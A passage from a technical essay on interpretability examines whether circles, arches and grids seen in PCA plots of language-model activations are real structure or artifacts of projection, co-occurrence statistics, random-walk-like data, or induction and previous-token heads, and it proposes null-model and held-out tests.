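because the sine terms for r steps forward and r steps back cancel. The wave comes out unchanged except for the factor in square brackets, which makes it an eigenvector with that factor as its eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. If similarity falls with every further step around the cycle, the slowest waves, with k = 1, have the largest eigenvalue, and the dots land at

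√(2κ₁/n) · ( cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n) )

This is a perfect circle. The derivation doesn't depend on how fast similarity falls, so a gentle decline and a steep one produce the same circle and differ only in how much of the variance it accounts for.

In an open sequence, such as years, the two ends upset the exact cancellation, but the components stay close to waves. The first runs from one end of the sequence to the other in half a wave. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the other way round. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis and colleagues proved this for points spaced evenly from 0 to 1 whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. With many points, the first two components approach

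sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

up to a small constant. They also report a later result by de Leeuw that doesn't need the exact formula. Their table of dissimilarities belongs to a class of matrices for which the first eigenvector always rises steadily and the second always has a single peak, so the plot must be a horseshoe.

Something similar happens on grids. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, related the principal components of physical systems on grids to waves across the grid. The systems obey the same rules at every location, and the grids can have any number of dimensions.

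### Seven points with only an order

The smallest useful example has seven points and no noise. Start at the origin and take a step of length one along the first axis, then a step of length one along the second, and so on, always in a direction perpendicular to all earlier steps. The points are

x₁ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), …, x₇ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

The squared distance between any two of them is the number of steps between them. Here the eigenvectors are exact cosines,

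uₖ(i) = √(2/7) · cos(πk(i − ½)/7)

with eigenvalues κₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/7)). The six eigenvalues are 5.05, 1.33, 0.64, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.26, which add up to 8. The first component therefore holds 63% of the variance and the second 17%. The dots land here:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.38 |
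| 6 | −0.94 | 0.14 |
| 7 | −1.17 | 0.55 |

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second column is a fixed multiple of the square of the first, minus a constant, so the seven dots lie exactly on a parabola. The plot keeps 80% of the variance.

In the full space, the path turns at a right angle at every step. Each turn leads into a new dimension, so the path is not an arch lying in a plane. PCA did not make the arch by bending a straight line, since seven points on a line would have appeared as a line, with 100% of the variance on the first component. Neighbouring points are all exactly 1 apart in the full space but between 0.48 and 0.67 apart in the plot, because most of each step lies in the dimensions that the plot leaves out.

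Nothing distinguishes the fourth point from the others, although the path appears to turn back there. All stretches of the path of the same length have the same shape. Dropping the last two points and rerunning PCA moves the turn to the third point. Similarly, a plot of the years 1900 to 1999 would turn near 1950 even if no year were special, though a historian might be tempted to explain the turn by events around that time.

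### Random walks, votes and smooth signals

Nobody has to arrange perpendicular steps by hand. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular anyway. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does with such a walk. As the walk gets longer, the share of variance on component k tends to

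6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The components are cosines of rising frequency, and plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different rates. In a walk of 1,000 steps through 10,000 dimensions, the computed curves nearly coincided with the formula. The steps can follow almost any distribution with mean zero, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

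Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied another kind of plot, which uses PCA to project the path of all a network's weights through training. They made these plots for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The curves from the middle of its training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. The plots look similar even though training, unlike a random walk, makes the network better at its task.

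The formula also gives a baseline for high percentages of explained variance. In a long random walk, the first six components explain 91% of the variance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components explain 95% of the variance for the 150 character counts. This is weaker evidence for a low-dimensional curve than it seems, because a walk that took a new direction with every character would come close to that figure.

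Even when data have a real order, a projection can add a bend. Diaconis and colleagues mapped the 401 members of the US House of Representatives who voted on at least 90% of the roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance between two members as the share of 669 votes on which the two differed, transformed to shrink large distances more than small ones. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the raw votes gave a similar picture. The order of members along the horseshoes mostly agreed with ratings from two outside organisations that score members by how liberal their votes are.

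To explain the bend, they used a model in which each member stands somewhere on a straight line from left to right. Each bill cuts the line at a random place, and everyone on one side votes yes while everyone on the other side votes no. Two members disagree whenever a cut falls between them, so the squared distance between their voting records, treated as lists of numbers, is proportional to the distance between them on the line. The same rule holds in the seven-point example, where every step adds a new perpendicular direction. A straight political dimension therefore turns into an arch when it is recorded through hundreds of votes. Activations may work similarly if many features each switch on at a different point along a scale, such as one feature for temperatures above freezing and another for temperatures above body heat.

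Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from neural recordings that change smoothly over time, even when nothing in them oscillates. Smoothness across space has the same effect, as do small shifts in time between otherwise similar signals. In their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that high-variance components will often form "apparently interpretable shapes" when plotted against each other. The same thing happens in genetics, where people who live near each other tend to be related. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012), Frichot, Schoville and colleagues note that this alone creates periodic patterns on maps of the components, which researchers can mistake for traces of particular migrations.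 They built a version of PCA that models the similarity between neighbours and removes its effect.

The objection applies to the plane, the bend, and the turning point that a plot adds, but not to the order of the years or weekdays. Nearby years or weekdays must already be similar in the activations, whether because of the network's own computation or because of the words that appear near them in the training text.

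### Seven unrelated days

PCA also produces a plot when the points have no order. Suppose a model treats the seven weekdays as unrelated labels, so their class means are all equally far apart. K then has six equal eigenvalues, and every plane in the six-dimensional space spanned by the means keeps exactly 2/6, or 33%, of the variance. This is the minimum for any two-dimensional PCA plot of seven means, and it is reached here without any structure in the data. The corresponding figure is 18% for twelve months and 2% for a hundred years.

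Since all planes capture the same variance, sampling noise determines which one PCA returns. One plane shows the seven dots as a perfect heptagon in calendar order, and others show the same heptagon with the dots in any scrambled order.

But luck rarely produces the calendar order. Seven dots can be arranged around a centre in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and reflection. A random plane therefore has one chance in 360 of showing the weekdays in calendar order, and even then the dots may not form a neat ring. For months, the chance is about one in 20 million. If the researcher looked at only one plot and it shows the days in order, that is fairly good evidence that the class means aren't equidistant.

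Searching through many views weakens that evidence for weekdays. Six components give 15 pairs to plot, so Mistral 7B's 32 layers give 480 views. If the weekday means were equidistant, a researcher who looked at all 480 would find the right order 1.3 times on average. Looking beyond the first pair of components can be reasonable, since Engels and colleagues usually found their circles on the second and third, but a paper should still report how many views were examined.

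### Fifty points in 4,096 dimensions

Points drawn at random can also appear to vary far more in some directions than in others. Take 50 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of one along every direction. PCA on these points gives a first component along which their variance is about

(1 + √(4096/50))² ≈ 101

If one draws new points from the same source and projects them onto that component, their variance is 1.

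This happens because each point lies about 64 units from the origin (64² = 4,096) and the points are nearly perpendicular to each other. If a direction points at a single point, that point alone contributes a variance of about 64²/50, or 82. PCA finds a direction with slightly more variance by combining several points. Almost all the distances between points are within 1 of 90.5, so a cloud of noise in many dimensions is close to the equidistant arrangement above.

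The top two components explain only about 5% of the variance here, which is some reason for caution. In a real plot, noise is mixed with true differences, and readers can't tell from the percentage which part of a component will vanish in new data. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so the inflation is smaller than a hundredfold. The problem is worse when a researcher fits the projection to the labels, because the fitting favors chance patterns that match them.

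### One long vector

PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so one long vector can determine the first component. Suppose the class means for the seven days are perpendicular vectors, six of length one and the seventh of length five, perhaps because that word is rare and the model handles it differently. The first component then holds 81% of the variance and only separates the long vector from the other six, which all get the same coordinate. The second component is arbitrary and holds 4%. Lengthening one vector raises the plot's explained variance from 33% to 85% without adding any relation between the days.

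In real transformers, a few coordinates often have far larger variance than the rest. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, cite earlier work linking these outlier dimensions to token frequency. If the prompts contain words of very different frequency, the first component may mostly reflect frequency. They also cite evidence that some high-variance directions encode places and dates, so simply deleting the large coordinates could also remove that information.

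Acharya and colleagues' own experiments suggest that concepts may often lie in lower-variance directions. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token, the unembedding vector. The researchers ranked directions by how much the unembedding vectors vary along them, then located 27 concept vectors in that ranking, including male versus female and a verb versus its past tense. On average over 17 models, the highest-variance directions had to account for 93% of the total variance before they contained half of a concept vector, compared with 76% for a random vector. However, information about parts of speech lay more in the high-variance directions in six of the eight models tested for it.

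They obtained most of the concept vectors by subtracting the activation for one word from that for another, which cancels whatever the two words share and could produce this result by itself. They found the same pattern with sparse autoencoders on three models and linear probes on two, which makes that explanation less likely. A larger limitation here is that their ranking uses the variance of the unembedding vectors, while a PCA plot uses the variance of the activations, which may differ. So the study makes it plausible that the first components of an activation plot miss a concept, but doesn't demonstrate it.

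### Rings that PCA hides

A projection can also hide a shape that is in the data. Points on a ring of radius one have a variance of ½ along each of the ring's two axes. If the data also vary along two unrelated directions, with a variance of 1 each, the first two principal components show a shapeless cloud with two thirds of the total variance, and the ring appears only on the third and fourth. Dyer and Kording give another example, in which points trace the outline of a dinosaur. The outline has the same principal components as a plain oval cloud, so the components don't show that the points lie along a single curve.

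Besides the plot under cosine distance, Marchetti offers two further arguments that PCA hid a ring in the fossil teeth, but both are weak. One concerns the distribution of the distances. For random points on a circle, the cosine distance y between pairs has the density

1 / ( π √(y(2 − y)) )

which is U-shaped, with most pairs either very close or nearly opposite. The teeth also give a U-shaped histogram. But about 75% of their variance lies along one direction, and any centred cloud that is this elongated will have most of its points near one of two opposite directions. That would produce a U-shape without a ring.

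The other argument is that the teeth have only one intrinsic dimension. Several rules for counting important components gave two, and Marchetti subtracted one to allow for a curved manifold. That subtraction assumes the curvature the argument is supposed to support.

### Patterns that come with high dimension

Some geometric findings can be wrong even when no projection is involved. Several studies report that language models represent categories and hierarchies geometrically, with perpendicular vectors for separate concepts and the members of a category at the corners of a polytope, a shape that generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to higher dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique, argues that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and reports that they appear even in settings where they should not.

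In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 1/64 of zero, so unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular without any training. Four random points in such a space almost always form a tetrahedron, because any four points that don't lie in one plane do. If a researcher defines the vector for "animal" as the mean of the vectors for particular animals, then the differences between those vectors and the mean have an average dot product of exactly zero with the mean, whatever the vectors are.

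This critique doesn't apply to every shape. Random vectors are perpendicular and form polytopes, but they almost never put twelve months in calendar order. A shape is stronger evidence for a claimed structure the less often data without that structure would produce it.

### Testing a shape against the projection

Researchers can find out how often that happens by building a null model, which is data without the claimed structure, and analysing it in exactly the same way as the real data. Acharya and colleagues ran a similar test on a method for carrying concept vectors from one language to another. Following a theory of concept geometry, they first rescaled the space using the directions and variances of the unembedding vectors. The rescaled method beat the plain one in 50.3% of 68 combinations of model and language pair. When they kept the real variances but replaced the directions with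 random ones, the rescaled method won in 51.0%, so the geometry that was important according to the theory had made no measurable contribution.

Each null model excludes a different explanation. Shuffling the labels tests whether the points have any order. A ring of months easily passes this test, and so would the seven-point walk. A test for a bend needs null data that have the same similarity between neighbours as the real data but are otherwise random. Climate researchers have long used this kind of null data to test for oscillations. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith used coloured noise, which is random but has successive values that resemble each other, instead of noise in which every value is independent.

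Using held-out data takes little extra work and guards against noise. Computing the components from half of the sentences and plotting the other half removes the hundredfold inflation. One can also hold out a whole label. If the seven class means are equidistant and PCA is fitted to only six of them, the seventh lands in the centre of the plot. If Thursday lands between Wednesday and Friday instead, the order is real. But the seven-point walk also passes this test. Its fourth point, when held out, lands exactly halfway between the third and the fifth, even though it lies 0.71 away from that midpoint in the full space. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the points lie on the curve in the plot.

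Distances in the full space distinguish these cases. The following table compares three ways to arrange seven points so that each has the same relation to its neighbours. The points in the middle row come from a walk that must return to its start after seven steps but is otherwise random, and their distances are averaged over many such walks. Squared distances are shown relative to the squared distance between neighbours.

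| Arrangement | One step apart | Two steps | Three steps | Variance on the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equidistant points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Closed random walk | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 66% |
| Flat ring | 1 | 3.25 | 5.05 | 100% |

The closed random walk and the flat ring both give a perfect circle on their first two components, but the walk's distances hardly grow after the second step. For open sequences, squared distances grow as 1, 2, 3 and so on in a random walk, and as 1, 4, 9 and so on along a straight line.

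Noise in the class means adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance and makes a flat ring look more like equidistant points. To avoid this, one can compute each class mean twice, as a and b, from separate halves of the sentences, and estimate the squared distance between classes i and j as

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out to zero.

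Later components also help show whether the projection produced the shape. If the only structure is similarity between neighbours, each component, or each pair in a closed sequence, should be a higher-frequency wave than the one before and explain less variance. A flat ring should leave almost no variance after the first pair. For an open sequence, changing the range is another test. If an arch's turning point moves from 1950 to 1930 when the range is cut off at 1960, the arch probably reflects only an ordered sequence.

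Many published shapes pass some of these tests. If the means for the months were equidistant, a projection would be very unlikely to put them in calendar order by chance. Modell and colleagues measured distances along the curve of years in GPT-2 and found an almost perfect order. A random walk would give the same result if each point were joined to its ten nearest neighbours, so their measurement is good evidence that the years are ordered but weak evidence that they lie on a smooth curve.

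In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors the networks learned for these numbers lay along a helix in the first three components, and the researchers asked whether the helix was a phantom oscillation.

First, they kept only the leading components, set the rest to zero, and ran the network on the result. Relatively few components recovered most of its accuracy. This result shows that the network needs little outside those components, but it can't distinguish a helix from a walk, because the leading components of a walk also preserve the order.

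Their other argument is better. The first two components for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones, and there is a physical reason for this, since protons and neutrons bind more tightly in pairs. An even–odd split changes sign at every step, so it is the fastest wave a sequence can have. When neighbours are similar, that wave ranks last among the components, as in the seven-point walk, where it has 3% of the variance. Similarity between neighbours therefore can't explain why the even–odd split appears in the first two components.

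## The case that training data and simple circuits leave the shape behind

On a third view, the shape is in the activations but comes from the training data or some generic mechanism. The months may form a circle because neighbouring months have similar activations, and that similarity may come from ordinary text, where January appears near February more often than near August. A network that compresses text will pick up this pattern whether or not it ever calculates with months. Other shapes form while a model reads a prompt, because some of its components routinely copy information from one word to the next. If this view is right, finding a circle or a grid is weak evidence about what the model does with it.

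### Months in Wikipedia

The most developed version of the argument comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start with word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model than a transformer. Programs such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j share a short window of text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The table that matters is

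Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ )

The entry Mᵢⱼ is zero when words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the word vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is Mᵢⱼ.

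Karkada and colleagues then assume translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so January and February should have about the same entry as November and December. Wikipedia fits this assumption well, for months and for years, and the entries fall off roughly exponentially with distance. The circle then follows from the previous section's derivation of waves, with word counts in place of similarities.

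The theorem also gives the sizes of the waves. For a cycle, the wave that completes n turns per year has a radius proportional to

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off, in units of half a year. If σ is large, the variances of successive waves shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as they do in a random walk. For twelve months, the first ring can then hold at most about 63% of the variance, provided the embedding has room for the rest. So the theory predicts a curve like the closed random walk in the previous section, not a flat ring.

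The same waves explain why linear probes can read the year of an event or the latitude of a city from activations, without assuming that the model has a dedicated timeline or map. A position on a line can be written as a sum of waves, so a weighted sum of the first r components recovers it approximately. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for time and 2 for places on a map.

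They computed M from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and fitted the exponential to it. They then compared the predicted shapes with those in trained word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For Gemma, they used the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The three sets of plots look much alike. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves approximately, but usually not their absolute sizes, because the real M has many negative eigenvalues.

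Gemma's circle isn't enough to establish what caused it, since any similarity that falls with distance would produce one. Some irregularities tie the shapes more closely to the text. The curve of years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which break the symmetry because Wikipedia covers them so heavily. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map, as they should if neighbouring states occur together more often. However, the researchers chose the theoretical model's two constants by eye for the states, and for Gemma they left out the first component because it mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

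### A circle without the months' own statistics

The obvious way to test this explanation is to remove the cause. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In practice they edited the table, setting Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, so that all the entries between months became zero. They then computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the PCA, because of its other meaning.)

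This might look like a refutation, but other words carry the season too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round. In the researchers' model, each such word has a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so in a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors hardly move. A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words also gave the circle after the edit. Adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead did not.

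The result depends on compression, because a factorisation with unlimited dimensions could reproduce the zeros exactly. Deleting the actual sentences would also have been a harsher test, because it would have pushed pairs of months below the chance level and removed some of the seasonal words.

The experiment makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to test, because deleting sentences about the calendar doesn't remove the calendar's structure from a corpus. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text, so their causal evidence is limited to word embeddings, and for Gemma they show only a resemblance.

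### Chords and stars

In an extension from October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replace the shift along a calendar with any group, which is a set of moves that one can combine and undo. If every move g in the group leaves the word statistics unchanged,

M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y)

then the embeddings consist of the group's elementary patterns, its irreducible representations. For shifts around a cycle, these are the familiar sines and cosines. On a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the first four components for the months matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

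Their new example is music. Transposing a chord moves it up or down the scale, and inversion exchanges major and minor. In Bach's 371 chorales, how often two of the 24 major and minor triads occur together depends mostly on how these moves relate them. A table with only 19 free numbers, one for each kind of relation, explains 82% of the variation in the actual co-occurrence table. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chord embeddings matched them with a cosine of 0.98. The chords are ordered around the circles by the circle of fifths. ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, showed the same pattern with a cosine of 0.91, but for that comparison Storan and colleagues estimated the statistics from the model's own activations. The comparison therefore tests whether the activations have the symmetry, but can't show that the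 symmetry came from the music.

The third example reinterprets an earlier report that language models' activations place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, arranged as in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the patterns are spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on a sphere, and they come in blocks of three, five and seven dimensions. The first block by itself looks like a sphere, but Storan and colleagues also found the later blocks in five of the seven models they examined, which a plain sphere wouldn't explain. Word embeddings from four old astronomy books, with only 131,000 words in total, placed the objects roughly where they belong, at an average cosine of 0.55. The researchers had picked the books because they guide readers around the sky, so the result shows that such text can supply the positions, but not how much of it a language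 model's training data contains.

### An autoencoder with nothing to calculate

Word embeddings reflect co-occurrence almost by definition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, asked whether the circle also appears in a network with a non-linear step and a different objective. They cut Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded for each chunk which of 10,000 common words it contained, as a list x of ones and zeros. An autoencoder squeezed this list into m numbers and tried to recover it, minimising

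‖x − ReLU(WᵀW x + b)‖²

Each column of W is one word's direction. With fewer dimensions than words, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so every word present also adds something to the reconstruction of others. This interference helps when two words tend to occur together, although the usual theory treats it as noise that the network has to suppress. For example, when "December" is in the text, "Christmas" probably is too, so a direction for "December" that points partly towards "Christmas" makes the reconstruction better.

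With m = 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they belong to. The network only has to reproduce the words it receives, which doesn't require any information about the order of the months.

The circle also depended on how many dimensions the network had. In a small version with twelve artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle, the features formed a ring when there were fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each feature had its own perpendicular direction, even though the data stayed the same. On the Wikipedia text, the month circle also disappeared as dimensions were added, while the Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that follow the correlations because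 they need smaller weights in total. So two models trained on identical text could differ in whether they have a month circle, for reasons unrelated to what they can do with months.

Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder that ignores word order is very different from a transformer. They show that correlated data and limited space are sufficient to produce the shape.

### The grid of words

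Word statistics from training can't explain every case. In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours on the grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of words to continue. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

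They averaged the activations for each word over the most recent part of the list and ran PCA on the 16 means. After a few hundred words or more, the first two components in the later layers showed the grid. To measure this without a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours on the grid:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly. From this order, they concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to do the task.

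They considered a simpler explanation, in which the model just copies neighbours it has already seen. If one sighting of a word is enough, the copying model's accuracy after l words on a graph of n nodes would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 16 words, this reaches 99.8% after 100 steps, while Llama takes about 1,000 to reach 90%. A version that requires two sightings didn't fit either. But both versions assume perfect recall, so their failure doesn't rule out a copying mechanism that improves gradually as evidence accumulates.

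ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) proposes that Llama solves the task with a well-known mechanism that uses two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. An induction head then attends to positions right after earlier occurrences of the current word and predicts the words found there. If "bird" once followed "apple", the pair of heads predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, any word that has followed another is one of its neighbours, so this rule always predicts a legal step.

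The post ranks all 1,024 heads in Llama by how strongly they show each behaviour on a repeated random sequence, then sets the output of the top-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid task | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | visible |
| 32 random others | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | visible |
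| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the grid stayed and most of the ability went. An intact grid is therefore not enough for the task. The previous-token heads turn out to matter for both, and the post explains why. If each word's activation takes in something of the word before it, then averaging over many occurrences gives the word plus the mean of its neighbours:

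ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) · Σ eⱼ, summed over the neighbours N(i) of word i

To test the effect of mixing alone, the researchers generated 16 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear 4-by-4 grid after one round.

This happens because mixing amplifies slow waves across the grid, where neighbours have similar values and reinforce each other, and cancels fast ones, where neighbours have opposite values. By the formula, the first two components should hold about 37% of the variance after mixing, compared with 13% for unrelated vectors. If the random vectors have length one, the squared distance between words away from the edges of a large grid is 1.5 for neighbours, about 2.3 at two steps and 2.5 at anything further. Words beyond the immediate neighbours are therefore almost equally far apart, yet the PCA projection looks like a sheet. The Dirichlet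 energy includes only the distances between neighbours, so a fall in it is as consistent with this arrangement as with a real sheet.

Individual activations in Llama are consistent with the mixing account. When "math" came after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words, and when it came after "egg", its activation lay towards the average for "egg". A reader who saw only the plot might mistake these in-between points for intermediate places on a map.

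The post acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the list, but the grid becomes visible only after many words. The averages cover a fixed number of recent positions, so once that window is full, the delay can't come from having too few occurrences to average. Real heads also pass the previous activation through a low-rank matrix instead of adding it unchanged. The matrix keeps only a small part of the activation and may transform that part, and the network repeats this process over many layers. The post mentions a theory by Yang and others in which such mixing builds up across layers and context, which may explain the delay.

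An intervention by Park and colleagues, which they call rudimentary, is harder to reconcile with the idea that the shape is a mere by-product. They replaced only the first two principal components of the current word's activation with those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Replacing three components raised the figure to 68%. These components therefore affect the output, but they also help to distinguish the 16 words, so the change may simply make later heads treat "apple" as "sand" and look up what followed "sand".

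A trace of the preceding word produces the grid. Induction heads match on that same trace, so in that sense the model uses it. It remains doubtful whether anything in the model uses the grid's layout, for instance to work out which word lies two steps to the right.

### A map the model can't read

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, all openly available, on grids and simple lines of words.

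The first test used the same random walk but changed its place in the conversation. The walk was either at the start of the model's own answer, so that the model only had to continue it, or in the user's message, so that the model had to give the next word in its reply. The grid or line formed about equally well in both places, if anything slightly better in the user's message. Yet the models continued the walk reliably when it was in their own answer and struggled when it was in the user's message. We would expect this from an induction circuit, which looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text. A few formatting tokens separate the user's message from the reply, so the current token is no longer a word on the grid and the lookup gives nothing useful.

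In the second test, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairs of words two steps apart in the same direction. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% right. Randomly picking any neighbour seen in the walk gives 33% on the one-step version of the rule. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The models' activations also reflected the grid less faithfully for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Four commercial reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids, although nobody outside the companies could check whether their activations contained a grid.

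Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are largely inert. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that this depends on the prompt. They placed up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own random walk, its own assignment of words to the grid, and the correct answers. Accuracy on the two-steps-right task rose on every layout they tried in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

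Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly improved the representation of the final grid. A probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy stayed almost the same. The grid did move to different directions in activation space, so a probe trained with examples failed without them. To test whether the model used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly erased the small subspace from which the probe read it, and compared the damage with the damage from erasing an unrelated subspace of the same size. The difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples. They describe the model's use of the grid as still partial, and part of the gain in accuracy came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. Even so, a plot of the grid would have looked much the same whether the model was using it a little or a lot.

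### What an untrained network already contains

Some patterns appear without training data or a trained circuit. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) plots all 2,560 coordinates of the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-4B across its 32 layers. For every prompt, the lines fan out into a widening band with a lattice of diamonds inside. A copy of the model with random weights gives the same band and lattice, as do untrained image and audio networks. Both come from drawing thousands of oscillating lines on top of each other. Training adds a narrowing of the band and uneven density.

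Untrained copies gave a very different result for meaning. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), Nalagatla looked for coordinates whose sign separates a category of words, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. Of 175 categories, 161 passed the threshold in trained Qwen, 137 in Gemma 3-4B and all 175 in Mistral 7B. In randomly initialised versions of the same models, the numbers were 0, 0 and 11. Words with similar input vectors stay somewhat similar after passing through random layers, which may explain the 11 categories that passed in Mistral.

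*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with sparse autoencoders on versions of those models with random weights. A common way to score an autoencoder's features is to have a language model describe each one and then predict from the description where it will be active. The scores for random networks came close to those for trained ones, while a control stayed near chance. Researchers who filter activations through a sparse autoencoder before plotting them therefore cannot cite the interpretability of its features as evidence that the network learned anything.

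Whether activations reflect the structure of sequences can depend on how difficult the data is. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) generates text from a hidden process with known states, then tests whether groups of activations follow each other as the true states do. Lower scores mean smaller errors.

| How clearly the text reveals the states | Trained | Untrained | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
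| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, an untrained transformer does about as well as a trained one, because the states can already be recovered from the input. Training makes a clear difference only in the middle case. Shuffling the labels raised the error to 0.379 in the easy case, so a comparison with shuffled labels would have made that result look like an effect of training.

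Other published shapes, like the dates of the year discussed earlier, can mix both kinds of structure. Gemma 2 splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens. Karkada and colleagues see the resulting stripes in their table of similarities. An untrained copy of the model would probably show the stripes but not the order of the years. Comparison with an untrained copy would be less informative for the grid of words, because previous-token heads develop during training. A random network should not produce the grid, but the grid could still be a by-product of those heads in the trained network.

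### Where a shape comes from and what it is for

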